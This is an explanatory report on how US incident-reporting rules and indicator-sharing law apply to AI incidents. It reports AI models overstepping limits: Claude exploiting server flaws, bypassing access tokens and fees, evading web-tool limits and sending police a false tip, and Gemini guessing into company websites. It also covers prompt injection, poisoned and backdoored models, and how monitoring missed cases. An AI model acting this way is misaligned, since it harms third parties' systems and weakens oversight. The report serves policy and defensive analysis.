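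Finding that cause requires different evidence from finding an intruder. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such cases to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. If a federal agency's commercial agent did something similar, the agency would have logs of the agent's tool calls and perhaps some of its reasoning, but only the developer would have the training records.

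## Reporting an AI incident to the government

Working out why an AI system misbehaved can take months, but the deadlines for reporting an incident range from one hour to seven days. An organisation therefore usually has to report before it knows whether an attack or a malfunction caused the problem.

Whether an organisation must report an AI incident depends on what kind of organisation it is. In *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, Mascellino (2026) wrote in November that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. Defence contractors have a separate duty to report to the Department of Defense. Congress has also ordered companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, to report incidents, but the rule implementing this requirement is not yet in force.

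### Civilian agencies

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to report incidents to the federal incident centre, which CISA runs. CISA's notification guidelines give an agency one hour to report after its central security team or IT department identifies an incident that may have compromised a federal system. The agency can report before it knows the cause, sending its best estimates and correcting them later.

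For the benefits office, the one-hour deadline would start running when the department's security team identified the assistant's email as an incident, not when a clerk noticed something odd. The office could take a week to pass on the clerk's suspicion and the department could still meet the deadline.

An agency must also tell CISA and OMB within an hour of deciding that an incident is "major", and must notify Congress within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that a major incident has occurred. Under OMB's January 2025 guidance, an incident is major if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to the public confidence, civil liberties, or health and safety of the American people. Under the same guidance, a breach of personal information is major if it is likely to cause the same kinds of harm, or if someone without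 authority has seen, changed, deleted or removed the personal information of at least 100,000 people.

This test is about harm, so it applies to AI systems as written. The 100,000 threshold is less helpful. A tampered model that wrongly turned down 2,000 claimants would fall far short of it, and officials would have to decide whether the damage to civil liberties or public confidence was enough to make the incident major. The theft of ten files would rarely be a major incident, though the theft of a single file could be if it contained the address of a protected witness.

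CISA released a new reporting form on November 9, 2026. According to Mascellino, the form records whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and it uses terms from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue to describe the attacker's activity. CISA hopes better data will help it connect incidents that would otherwise look separate.

The hidden instruction in the claimant's letter fits none of the four categories well. It involved no malware, and social engineering normally means deceiving a person. An agent that exceeded its instructions without any attacker would be even harder to classify. "Insider threat" may be the closest match, since the agent used its own account. If two agencies received the same letter and one reported it as "social engineering" and the other as "hacking", CISA would find it harder to connect the two reports. The AI techniques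 that MITRE added to ATT&CK in October should reduce this problem if agencies learn to use them.

### Defence contractors

A standard clause in defence contracts requires contractors to report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it. The clause applies if the incident affects covered defence information (unclassified but sensitive material, such as technical drawings), a system that handles it, or the contractor's ability to provide support the department has designated operationally critical.

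The clause defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks that result in a compromise or an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or the information in it. It sets no minimum size for an incident. The word "potentially" could extend the definition to a hidden instruction that reached an AI assistant on a covered system but failed to extract any information, although a contractor that reported every suspicious email on that basis would send the department more reports than it wants.

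The contractor must also search for further signs of compromise, keep images of the affected systems and relevant monitoring data for at least 90 days, and submit any malicious software it isolates. A disk image will preserve a malicious model file, but it may not include the text an agent was reading when it went wrong. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, the contractor may not have the relevant machine. The clause partly addresses this by requiring contractors to ensure that cloud providers holding covered information follow the same reporting and preservation rules.

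*Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reported in October that upcoming rules on controlled unclassified information would place a similar duty on other government contractors, requiring them to report breaches within 72 hours.

### Critical infrastructure operators

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022 and left the details to CISA. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for a final one. In July 2026, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* attributed part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, and it was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino.

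Major rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so even a rule published the next day would probably not have been in force by early December. The act's reporting duties therefore do not yet bind anyone. The final text was not public in October, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a post by the law firm Wiley Rein, so the 2024 proposal remains the best guide to what operators may have to do.

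Once a final rule is in effect, an operator will have 72 hours to report an incident after it reasonably believes that one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposal would apply to about 316,000 organisations. They would have to report a "substantial cyber incident", meaning one that leads to any of these results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the operator's systems or network
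- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business or to deliver goods or services
- unauthorised access to its systems or nonpublic information through a compromised cloud provider, another company that hosts its data, or the supply chain

CISA's explanation of the proposal lists the type, volume, impact and duration of a loss as factors in judging whether it is a "substantial loss", but CISA set no numeric threshold. The proposal also requires actual harm to a system or its information, whereas the definition for federal agencies includes imminent danger. If an AI assistant read a malicious instruction and ignored it, an agency might have to report the attempt, but an operator would not.

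The final rule may be narrower than the proposal. Mascellino reports that many comments on the proposal asked for a smaller scope, less burden and closer alignment with other federal reporting rules. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). If CISA raises the threshold, AI incidents that leave every server running are among the most likely to fall below it.

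### Three AI incidents under these rules

The table applies the three sets of duties to a theft of model weights, a poisoned model that gives wrong answers while every server works normally, and a prompt injection that makes an agent send out one file. The last column follows the 2024 proposal.

| Incident | Civilian agency | Defence contractor | Critical infrastructure operator, if the proposal were in force |
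|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Report within one hour | Report within 72 hours if the weights or the system holding them are covered | Depends on "substantial"; probably yes for a leading model |
| Poisoned model | Report within one hour of identifying likely tampering | Report within 72 hours if the model affects covered systems or information | Depends on "substantial", unless it seriously affects safety or disrupts services |
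| One file sent out | Report within one hour; rarely a major incident | Report within 72 hours if the file is covered | Normally no, unless the attacker came in through a supplier |

Suppose an intruder copies a model that the benefits department trained on its own case files. The copying is a loss of confidentiality, so the department must report it within an hour. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so the intruder may be able to recover some claimants' records from the weights. The department would struggle to say how many, which makes it hard to decide whether the incident is major under OMB's 100,000-person threshold. If the intruder had copied only an unmodified public model, the copy would have revealed nothing secret, but the department would still have to report the break-in.

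A defence contractor might have no duty to report stolen weights if it kept them on a system with no covered information, even if the military used the same model. The proposed critical infrastructure rule could fill that gap, because a large AI developer would probably count as part of the information technology sector. The theft would not interrupt the developer's service, so it would be reportable only if the loss of confidentiality was substantial. The loss of a leading model's weights should qualify, since they may be the company's most valuable asset. It would be easier to argue that the theft of an obsolete model was not substantial. Copying a model through ordinary queries might not be reportable, because the thief would have used a valid account without breaking into any system.

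The poisoned model is the hardest of these incidents to report, mainly because it is hard to recognise. If an attacker altered the department's model so that it understated claimants' incomes, the model and the case records would both lose integrity. The federal definition covers this even though no server failed. It would also cover a model poisoned before the department downloaded it, once false answers began to corrupt case records. But staff would at first see only a run of bad decisions, and an ordinary model error is not necessarily a security incident. The one-hour reporting period would begin only when the security team had reason to suspect tampering, perhaps months after the first wrong answer.

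Whether a critical infrastructure company would have to report a poisoned model would depend largely on what it used the model for. A model that recommended the wrong chemical doses at a water plant could seriously affect safety, and the company would have to report it under the proposal without showing that the loss of integrity was substantial. The company would probably not have to report a model that misrouted customers' complaints. A bank whose model wrongly rejected one loan application in fifty would have to decide whether the loss of integrity was substantial, and two banks could reasonably disagree. If the bank switched the model off and had to stop lending for a week, it would probably have to report the disruption.

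Whether an organisation must report the leak of a single file depends on what kind of organisation it is and how the attacker got in. An agency must report it, because the law on federal incidents sets no minimum size, and a defence contractor must report it if the file is covered. A hospital whose AI assistant emailed out one patient's file would not normally have suffered a substantial loss of confidentiality, so it would have no duty under the proposal (though health privacy law might impose one). That could change if the attacker had first broken into the company hosting the assistant. The test for access through a compromised supplier omits the word "substantial", so on its face one file would be enough. A poisoned model from a supplier would not automatically meet that test, because a wrong answer from the model does not give anyone access.

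### Whether AI needs its own reporting rules

A civilian agency must report all three incidents once it recognises them. This supports the view that existing definitions cover real harm and that new rules for AI would mostly produce duplicate reports. A company that suffers one intrusion may already have to notify several federal and state bodies. More reports would also add to the work of CISA's reduced staff.

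The argument for AI-specific rules is stronger when the harm spreads beyond the organisation that runs the model, because existing duties generally fall on the organisation whose systems or information are at risk. When a developer's agent breaks into someone else's website, the website's owner may have to report the break-in but may know nothing about the agent. The developer has the model's records and may have no duty to share them. Near misses can also go unreported. If an agent tries and fails to break out of a test, nobody outside has suffered an incident, but other developers could still learn from the attempt.

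A general incident-reporting law can cover AI incidents that a law written for AI leaves out. California's law on frontier models, as signed in September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, generally within 15 days. The theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The federal proposal could require a report of the same theft much sooner, even if no one was hurt, if the loss was substantial.

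A separate definition of an AI incident would therefore add little for federal agencies. They need forms with fields for the model, its inputs and its tools, such as those Pustozerova and colleagues propose. The more serious gap is in reporting by developers. Requiring them to notify both CISA and the affected organisation when one of their agents enters an outside system without permission could close most of that gap. The requirement would have to specify clearly when the deadline starts running, but it would not need a new theory of AI harm.

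### The voluntary playbook

A company with no duty to report an AI incident can still report it. In January 2025 CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies, other federal agencies and foreign governments. CISA said the playbook would guide partners in sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and explain what CISA might do with that information.

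The playbook's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident closely follows the federal definition of an ordinary incident, but it also includes harm that the AI system enables or creates in other systems. It therefore covers the case of the claimant's letter, in which the model was undamaged and the harm occurred in the mail system and the records database.

Its checklist covers what happened, how the organisation detected it, which AI system and components the incident affected, who uses the system, the technical evidence, and anything known about the attacker. To report the letter, the benefits office could supply the hidden text, the receiving email address and the assistant's tool calls. An AI vendor might recognise the hidden instruction from another customer's logs. The office should also give the model version and settings, even if the form doesn't ask for them.

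After receiving a report, CISA may compare it with other information, pass it to partners who can help, warn organisations that might be exposed, and publish an advisory. The playbook sets no deadline for these steps, so a company cannot rely on getting urgent help. A voluntary report can qualify for some legal protection against disclosure.

CISA based the playbook on two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary incident. Microsoft hosted the first in Reston, Virginia, in June 2024. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second in San Francisco that September, using a scenario set in the financial sector. About 150 AI specialists took part across the two. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives the aim as capturing information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents"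 and identifying how government and industry could share it.

Exercises of this kind are useful for revealing when participants do not know whom to call, but less useful for testing whether a form collects the right evidence, because the organisers invented the incident and already know what happened. They also cannot reproduce the reluctance of a company's lawyers to tell the government, and possibly competitors, about an embarrassing failure.

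Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, promised that the playbook would be "regularly updated". She left six days after its publication, when the administration changed, and CISA appears not to have issued a revised edition in the nearly two years since. There is no public account of anyone handling an incident under the playbook, though companies may have used it confidentially. The January 2025 edition predates the agent incidents of 2026, so the exercises could not have drawn on them.

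The Hugging Face break-in would have been a good test of incident reporting. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had half the evidence, and a coordinator that received both companies' reports might have connected the two before the companies did.

### Claude's actions on outside websites

Anthropic's disclosure in October 2026 shows why a short deadline may achieve little. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool.

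Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. On July 18, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip through a Philadelphia Police Department form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page did not contain one.

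The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, though Anthropic says it shared the finding on October 8. The police had received the tip in July but did not know about it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that they found it in the website's records only after Anthropic called, and that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

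If the notice is dated October 7, it reached the police 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic did not know that anything had happened for the first 72 of those days. A 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have required notice by October 1, six days earlier, and the police would still have waited 75 days. A one-hour deadline would have saved about nine days. Nearly all of the delay came from a failure to notice the incident, which none of these deadlines addresses.

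None of the three sets of federal duties clearly obliged Anthropic to report the tip. Even if the critical infrastructure rule had been in force, one false message entered in a public form and caught by a spam filter would hardly have counted as a substantial incident. The police found no sign that anyone had breached their systems. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content for its task rather than trying to mislead anyone. This is plausible because the task was to invent examples, but Claude's intent would have made little difference to a detective who spent a day on the tip.

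Some of the other cases look more like conventional intrusions. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the map's server. In another case, the same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the required fee. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on a university's server and used it to run commands there. If a federal agency found that an outsider had done any of these things to its systems, it would normally have to report the incident to CISA within an hour.

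Anthropic notified every agency involved and briefed the White House, which some news reports wrongly listed among the affected organisations. Anthropic did not name the agencies, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public therefore cannot tell which federal agencies had a duty to report or whether they met it. If an agency first learned of Claude's actions from Anthropic in October, it could have complied fully by reporting them within an hour of identifying the incident, no matter how long ago they had happened.

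Anthropic called the practical impact minimal and considered the cases much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed earlier, one of which it had also been late in finding. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

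Anthropic found three of the four incidents by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. Because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, it used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. It contained the fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

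The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known incidents again is a useful check on the method, but it is weaker evidence that there were no others, because a Claude model was judging the conduct of other Claude models and people could have read only a tiny share of the results.

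A federal agency that runs its own agents would have far fewer transcripts to search, but it might not have kept them. The benefits office could find an unauthorised email within days if it reviewed the assistant's tool calls every week. If it waited for a claimant to complain, the one-hour reporting deadline might not start until the following year. Shortening the deadline could even discourage organisations from looking for incidents, because the deadline starts only once an incident is identified.

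Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests. This step is necessary, but a monitor that catches known cases may miss new ones, just as a model trained on known attacks may miss new attacks. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who welcomed the voluntary disclosure but thought it underlined the need for independent verification.

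Not every developer has come forward as readily. In a test in May, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it.

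## Sharing AI indicators between agencies and companies

Reporting an incident to CISA helps protect other organisations only if they receive evidence they can search for in their own systems, in time to act on it. Agencies and companies already have a standard format for such evidence, an automatic way to send it and a federal law that encourages them to share it.

Suppose a developer in the benefits department downloads a public model that sorts letters by subject. A scanner finds a pickle file in the model that opens a reverse shell to an attacker's server. A hospital in another state downloaded the same model last month. The department doesn't know that, so it has to publish its evidence somewhere the hospital will look.

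### Personal data and handling labels

The scanner's alert gives the file's hash, the server's address and the name of the account that uploaded the model. It also gives the developer's name, because she saved the file in her personal folder. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, an organisation must review an indicator before sharing it and remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. It must therefore remove the developer's name, but it can keep the uploader's account name, even if that is a real person's name, because it helps to identify the threat. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the act.

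Checking an indicator for personal information before sharing it takes seconds for a file hash and much longer for text. A claimant's letter with a hidden instruction might also describe her illness and debts, so someone would have to remove everything except the instruction.

The department then chooses a Traffic Light Protocol label to show recipients how widely they may share the information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol.

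| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it directly |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels do not replace government classification and have no legal force, so they work only if recipients honour them. An attacker gains little from a hash beyond learning that someone has found the file. The department might label the record TLP:GREEN until the hosting website has removed the model, then reissue it as TLP:CLEAR.

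### Encoding a malicious model file

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard way to describe threats in JSON, a text format that programs can read. OASIS, an industry standards body, approved the current version, 2.1, in 2021. A STIX record consists of objects, such as an indicator, a malicious program or an attacker, and the relationships between them. With an invented hash, the department's indicator might look like this:

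```json
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--3f6b2c1e-8a4d-4e7b-9c52-d1a07f5e6b83",
  "created": "2026-12-01T15:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-12-01T15:00:00.000Z",
  "name": "Malicious pickle file in a letter-sorting model",
  "description": "Opens a reverse shell when a program loads it.",
  "indicator_types": ["malicious-activity"],
  "pattern": "[file:hashes.'SHA-256' = '7c1e9a40b3d25f680e4791acd86b3f125a90c7e41f3b8d26e7054c9b62ad18f3']",
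  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-12-01T15:00:00.000Z",
  "valid_until": "2027-12-01T15:00:00.000Z",
  "object_marking_refs": ["marking-definition--bab4a63c-aed9-4cf5-a766-dfca5abac2bb"]
}
```

The hospital's software uses the pattern to look for any file with that hash, and the last field refers to the standard definition of TLP:GREEN. A year is a reasonable validity period for a hash, because copies of the file may circulate for that long. The department would put the server's address in a separate indicator that expires after perhaps two weeks, because addresses go out of date sooner. It could also add an object describing the malicious code and relationships linking both indicators to it.

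Only the free text shows that the file belongs to a model, but the hospital's software doesn't need that information. STIX therefore works as well for a malicious model file as for any other malicious file.

These ordinary indicators may be most of what defenders need for now. Sandra Joyce, a vice president at Google's threat intelligence group, told a House subcommittee in June that leading models remain highly resistant to direct compromise, and that attackers instead target the libraries, connectors and configuration tools around them (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). Google has an interest in calling such models resistant because it sells them, but the AI entries in the KEV catalog fit her account.

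### Sending, checking and expiring the record

Organisations usually send STIX records over TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information). A TAXII server keeps records in collections. The department's software adds the new record to a collection over an encrypted web connection, and the server returns the number of objects it accepted and rejected. The hospital's software checks the server for new records at regular intervals. If it checks every ten minutes, it could have the hash within about ten minutes of the department sending it, without anyone at the hospital reading an email.

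CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) lets agencies and companies share indicators with each other. The Congressional Research Service explains that a participant agrees to the program in writing, sets up its own client server and connects it to its security equipment. Most indicators come from government agencies, though companies can contribute too. An organisation can also exchange indicators through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a hub for one sector such as health care or finance.

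The hospital should check the record before acting on it. If the department mistakenly submitted the hash of a harmless file that comes with every copy of PyTorch, deleting every match would break the hospital's systems. Staff can compare the hash with those of approved software, then search old download records. If they find the file, they can send back a sighting, a STIX object that records when and how often someone saw the indicator. If the department discovers a mistake, it can issue a new version of the record that revokes the old one. Otherwise, the hospital's software should stop using the indicator when it expires.

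Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) depends on participants' contributions, which have been unreliable. Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators participants shared through AIS fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. Such a large fall after one departure suggests that the feed had few other large contributors. These figures are several years old and don't count AI indicators separately. The number of indicators is also a poor measure of the feed's value, because thousands of stale network addresses would help a hospital less than the hash of one compromised model it has installed.

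### Encoding a poisoned document or a backdoor trigger

If someone plants a false guidance note in the benefits assistant's reference library, the department can encode the note's hash in STIX, as it did the pickle file's. STIX can also carry the whole file. But it has no standard field for the harmful sentence, or for the text a model receives after other software extracts it from a file. A STIX pattern can search the body of an email for a phrase, but the same search would usually fail on a PDF of the note because PDFs normally store text in compressed form.

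A recipient also needs to know that the note is dangerous only when an assistant retrieves it. The department can explain this in the description, but a program that reads the record will treat the note like any other malicious file. It might then search employees' laptops but not the reference library.

A backdoor trigger is harder to encode because STIX has no object for a model or a prompt. Suppose investigators find that a public model approves any claim containing a certain phrase. An analyst could list the model as software, with its name and version, and put the phrase in the description. Someone at another agency could read the phrase there, but that agency's software would not automatically search incoming letters for it or test the agency's own models with it.

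The standard fields also have no place for the model's ancestry, its settings or how often the trigger works. STIX has a confidence score from 0 to 100, but it measures how sure the sender is that the information is correct. An analyst who entered 94 because the trigger works 94% of the time would be misreporting their confidence in the information.

Anyone can extend STIX with new fields, but recipients can use those fields only if their software supports the extension. OASIS does not appear to have adopted an extension for AI. MITRE publishes its ATLAS catalogue in STIX format, so the department can link its record to a standard technique such as prompt injection, but the link identifies only the kind of attack.

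Another option is NOVA, an open-source rule language by the security researcher Thomas Roccia. Its rules recognise malicious prompts by keywords, by similarity of meaning or by using another model to evaluate them. STIX indicators can contain rules in other languages, so the department could send a NOVA rule in the pattern field. Only recipients that run NOVA could use it.

Until more recipients support the same extension, the practical course is to send whatever ordinary indicators the attack left, such as the email address in a hidden instruction, and attach the rest for a person to read.

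### What the 2015 law counts as an indicator

The 2015 act protects organisations that share "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures. It defines an indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" any of the following:

- malicious reconnaissance
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability, including unusual activity that seems to reveal one
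- a method of getting a legitimate user to help an attacker unwittingly
- malicious command and control, meaning an attacker's remote direction of a compromised system
- the harm that an incident causes or could cause, including a description of stolen information
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids its disclosure

The Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not specifically address AI. But the act defines a vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control, a definition broad enough to include a flaw in an AI model.

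The hidden instruction in a claimant's letter therefore fits well, because it is a method of exploiting a vulnerability to get files out of the department. The word "necessary" limits how much the department can share, because another agency needs the instruction but not the claimant's account of her illness.

A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot produce forbidden text fits the act less well, as it does the CVE rules. The act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. It excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service, which is probably all someone does by getting a chatbot to write an offensive poem. A jailbreak that gives an attacker access to an agent's accounts should qualify as a threat.

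A model's output can qualify as an indicator if it shows the harm an attack caused. The department could report that the assistant sent out ten files containing names and bank details, but would not need to include that information. A wrong answer would not qualify without some reason to suspect tampering.

Model weights are the hardest information to justify sharing under the act. A hash, a model name and a trigger are normally enough to identify a backdoored model, so it is difficult to argue that billions of weights are "necessary". The argument is more plausible when investigators suspect a backdoor but cannot find its trigger, because other experts would then need the weights to look for it. A company in that position should get legal advice before relying on the act.

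Companies also disagree with their customers, and sometimes with one another, about when repeated queries to a model become an attack. For example, the queries may be used for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Many developers do this legitimately with their own models. If a competitor does it secretly through valid accounts, the original model's developer might struggle to show more than a breach of its terms of service.

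Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, wants Congress to settle such cases. He told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what is needed for AI, but that the act would "absolutely" benefit from new definitions for things like distillation attacks. His view seems right, because most evidence of a compromised AI system already fits the act, and the doubtful cases are mainly copying and misuse.

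### The law's protections

The act shields a company from lawsuits over sharing an indicator if it follows the act's rules, including the review for personal data. Competitors can share indicators with each other without breaching antitrust law. Indicators that companies give the government are exempt from public disclosure laws. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* adds that the act protects legal privilege, limits regulators' use of the information, and authorises companies to monitor systems and operate defensive measures.

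These protections cover the sharing and not the incident itself. If an AI vendor tells CISA that its assistant leaked customers' records, nobody can sue the vendor for telling CISA, but the customers can still sue over the leak.

A company sharing an indicator with the government generally has to send it through Homeland Security's process to keep its protection from lawsuits. Exceptions include follow-up discussions about an indicator the company has already shared that way.

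### Whether the law is still in force

The act was in force in early December 2026, with an expiry date of December 11. Congress originally gave it ten years, which ended on September 30, 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), citing CISA's guidance, gives two gaps since then:

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| To September 30, 2025 | In force |
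| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| To January 30, 2026 | In force under the bill that reopened the government |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| To September 30, 2026 | In force under an appropriations act |
| To December 11, 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding bill |

The act still protects information that a company shared before a gap, but its protection for information shared during the gaps is less clear. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the February extension as retroactive to September 30, 2025. That would cover both gaps, but CISA's guidance treats them as periods without protection.

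On December 8, House lawmakers introduced a bill that would extend the act and fund the government until March 19, 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). If Congress does not pass this bill or another extension by December 11, companies may still share indicators, but the act will not protect anything they share after that.

A dispute over CISA and free speech, which has little to do with AI or indicators, has blocked a longer renewal. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the act by ten years, while the Senate version would not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security committee, will support a long extension only with new limits to address what he regards as CISA's past threats to free speech. The Trump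 administration wants a straightforward renewal. Prospects may improve in 2027, because Democrats will control the Senate and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, to lead the committee.

The lapses are a rough test of whether the act matters. Private exchanges of threat information continued during them, although the Congressional Research Service had warned that the exchanges might collapse without the act. The security chief of the health sector's ISAC said that the 2025 lapse had almost no effect on its members' sharing, according to Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" either, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

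Members of established information-sharing groups already have agreements, habits and lawyers who are used to sharing. A young company that makes AI agents has none of these, and it may wait to share until it knows whether the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act will last beyond the next funding bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) advised even existing participants to re-examine their sharing in case the act lapses again.

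### Between civilian, military and intelligence agencies

The 2015 act makes Homeland Security the main entry point for indicators from companies. The department must automatically pass them on, in real time where it can, to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. So if the hospital reports a second malicious file through AIS, all three officials named in section 5(b) should have access to the hash at about the same time.

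The NSA also works with companies directly. In September 2023 it announced an AI Security Center within its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which shares threat information with defence contractors and technology companies. The AI center's best-known public work is its guidance with CISA, the FBI and allied governments on deploying AI systems securely, published in 2024, and on protecting AI data, published in 2025. This guidance helps agencies set up AI assistants but doesn't provide indicators they can search for in their logs. The center may share indicators privately, but no public figures are available.

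The act lets the President create another entry point for companies' indicators, but not in the Defense Department or the NSA, because Congress was wary of giving the NSA a larger role. A developer that finds signs of foreign tampering may want to call the NSA's AI Security Center first, since the NSA knows most about foreign attackers. But to be sure of protection from lawsuits, it should send the indicator to CISA before doing so.

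Information moves more slowly from the intelligence agencies to everyone else because the agencies often classify indicators that could reveal how they obtained them, and someone must then decide what is safe to release. The usual solution is to release an unclassified version that omits the source. The Congressional Research Service notes that Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) can carry an unclassified indicator that came from a classified operation.

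Sharing a file hash is less likely to expose an agency's source than sharing a backdoor trigger. Many people could have come across a malicious file on a public website, so publishing its hash reveals little about who found it. But if the NSA learned a trigger phrase by intercepting an attacker's messages, sharing the phrase might alert the attacker to the interception, because hardly anyone else could have known it. Officials would have good reason to delay sharing it, perhaps for much longer than the three days CISA allows for its most urgent patches.

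The act also directs agencies to share classified indicators with company staff who hold security clearances. A cleared employee could learn the phrase in a secure room, but could not type it into the company's ordinary mail filter. The NSA could instead ask the model's developer to withdraw the model without explaining why. That would protect the source and future users, but offices that had already downloaded the model would not know what to look for in old letters.

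### The proposed AI sharing center

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Homeland Security would set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. AI companies could use it to share threat information with each other and brief the government, which could then warn businesses about problems such as flaws in models.

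There is no public sign that the AI-ISAC is operating. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, called it "a pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He knew of no launch date. Officials were still considering several options and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had.

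Existing groups had raised the same concern. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's center, welcomed the plan's emphasis on sharing but argued for using existing centers. Leading AI developers also have their own channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told the House subcommittee hearing where Joyce also testified that all six have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. He thought building on such relationships would be faster than creating new institutions.

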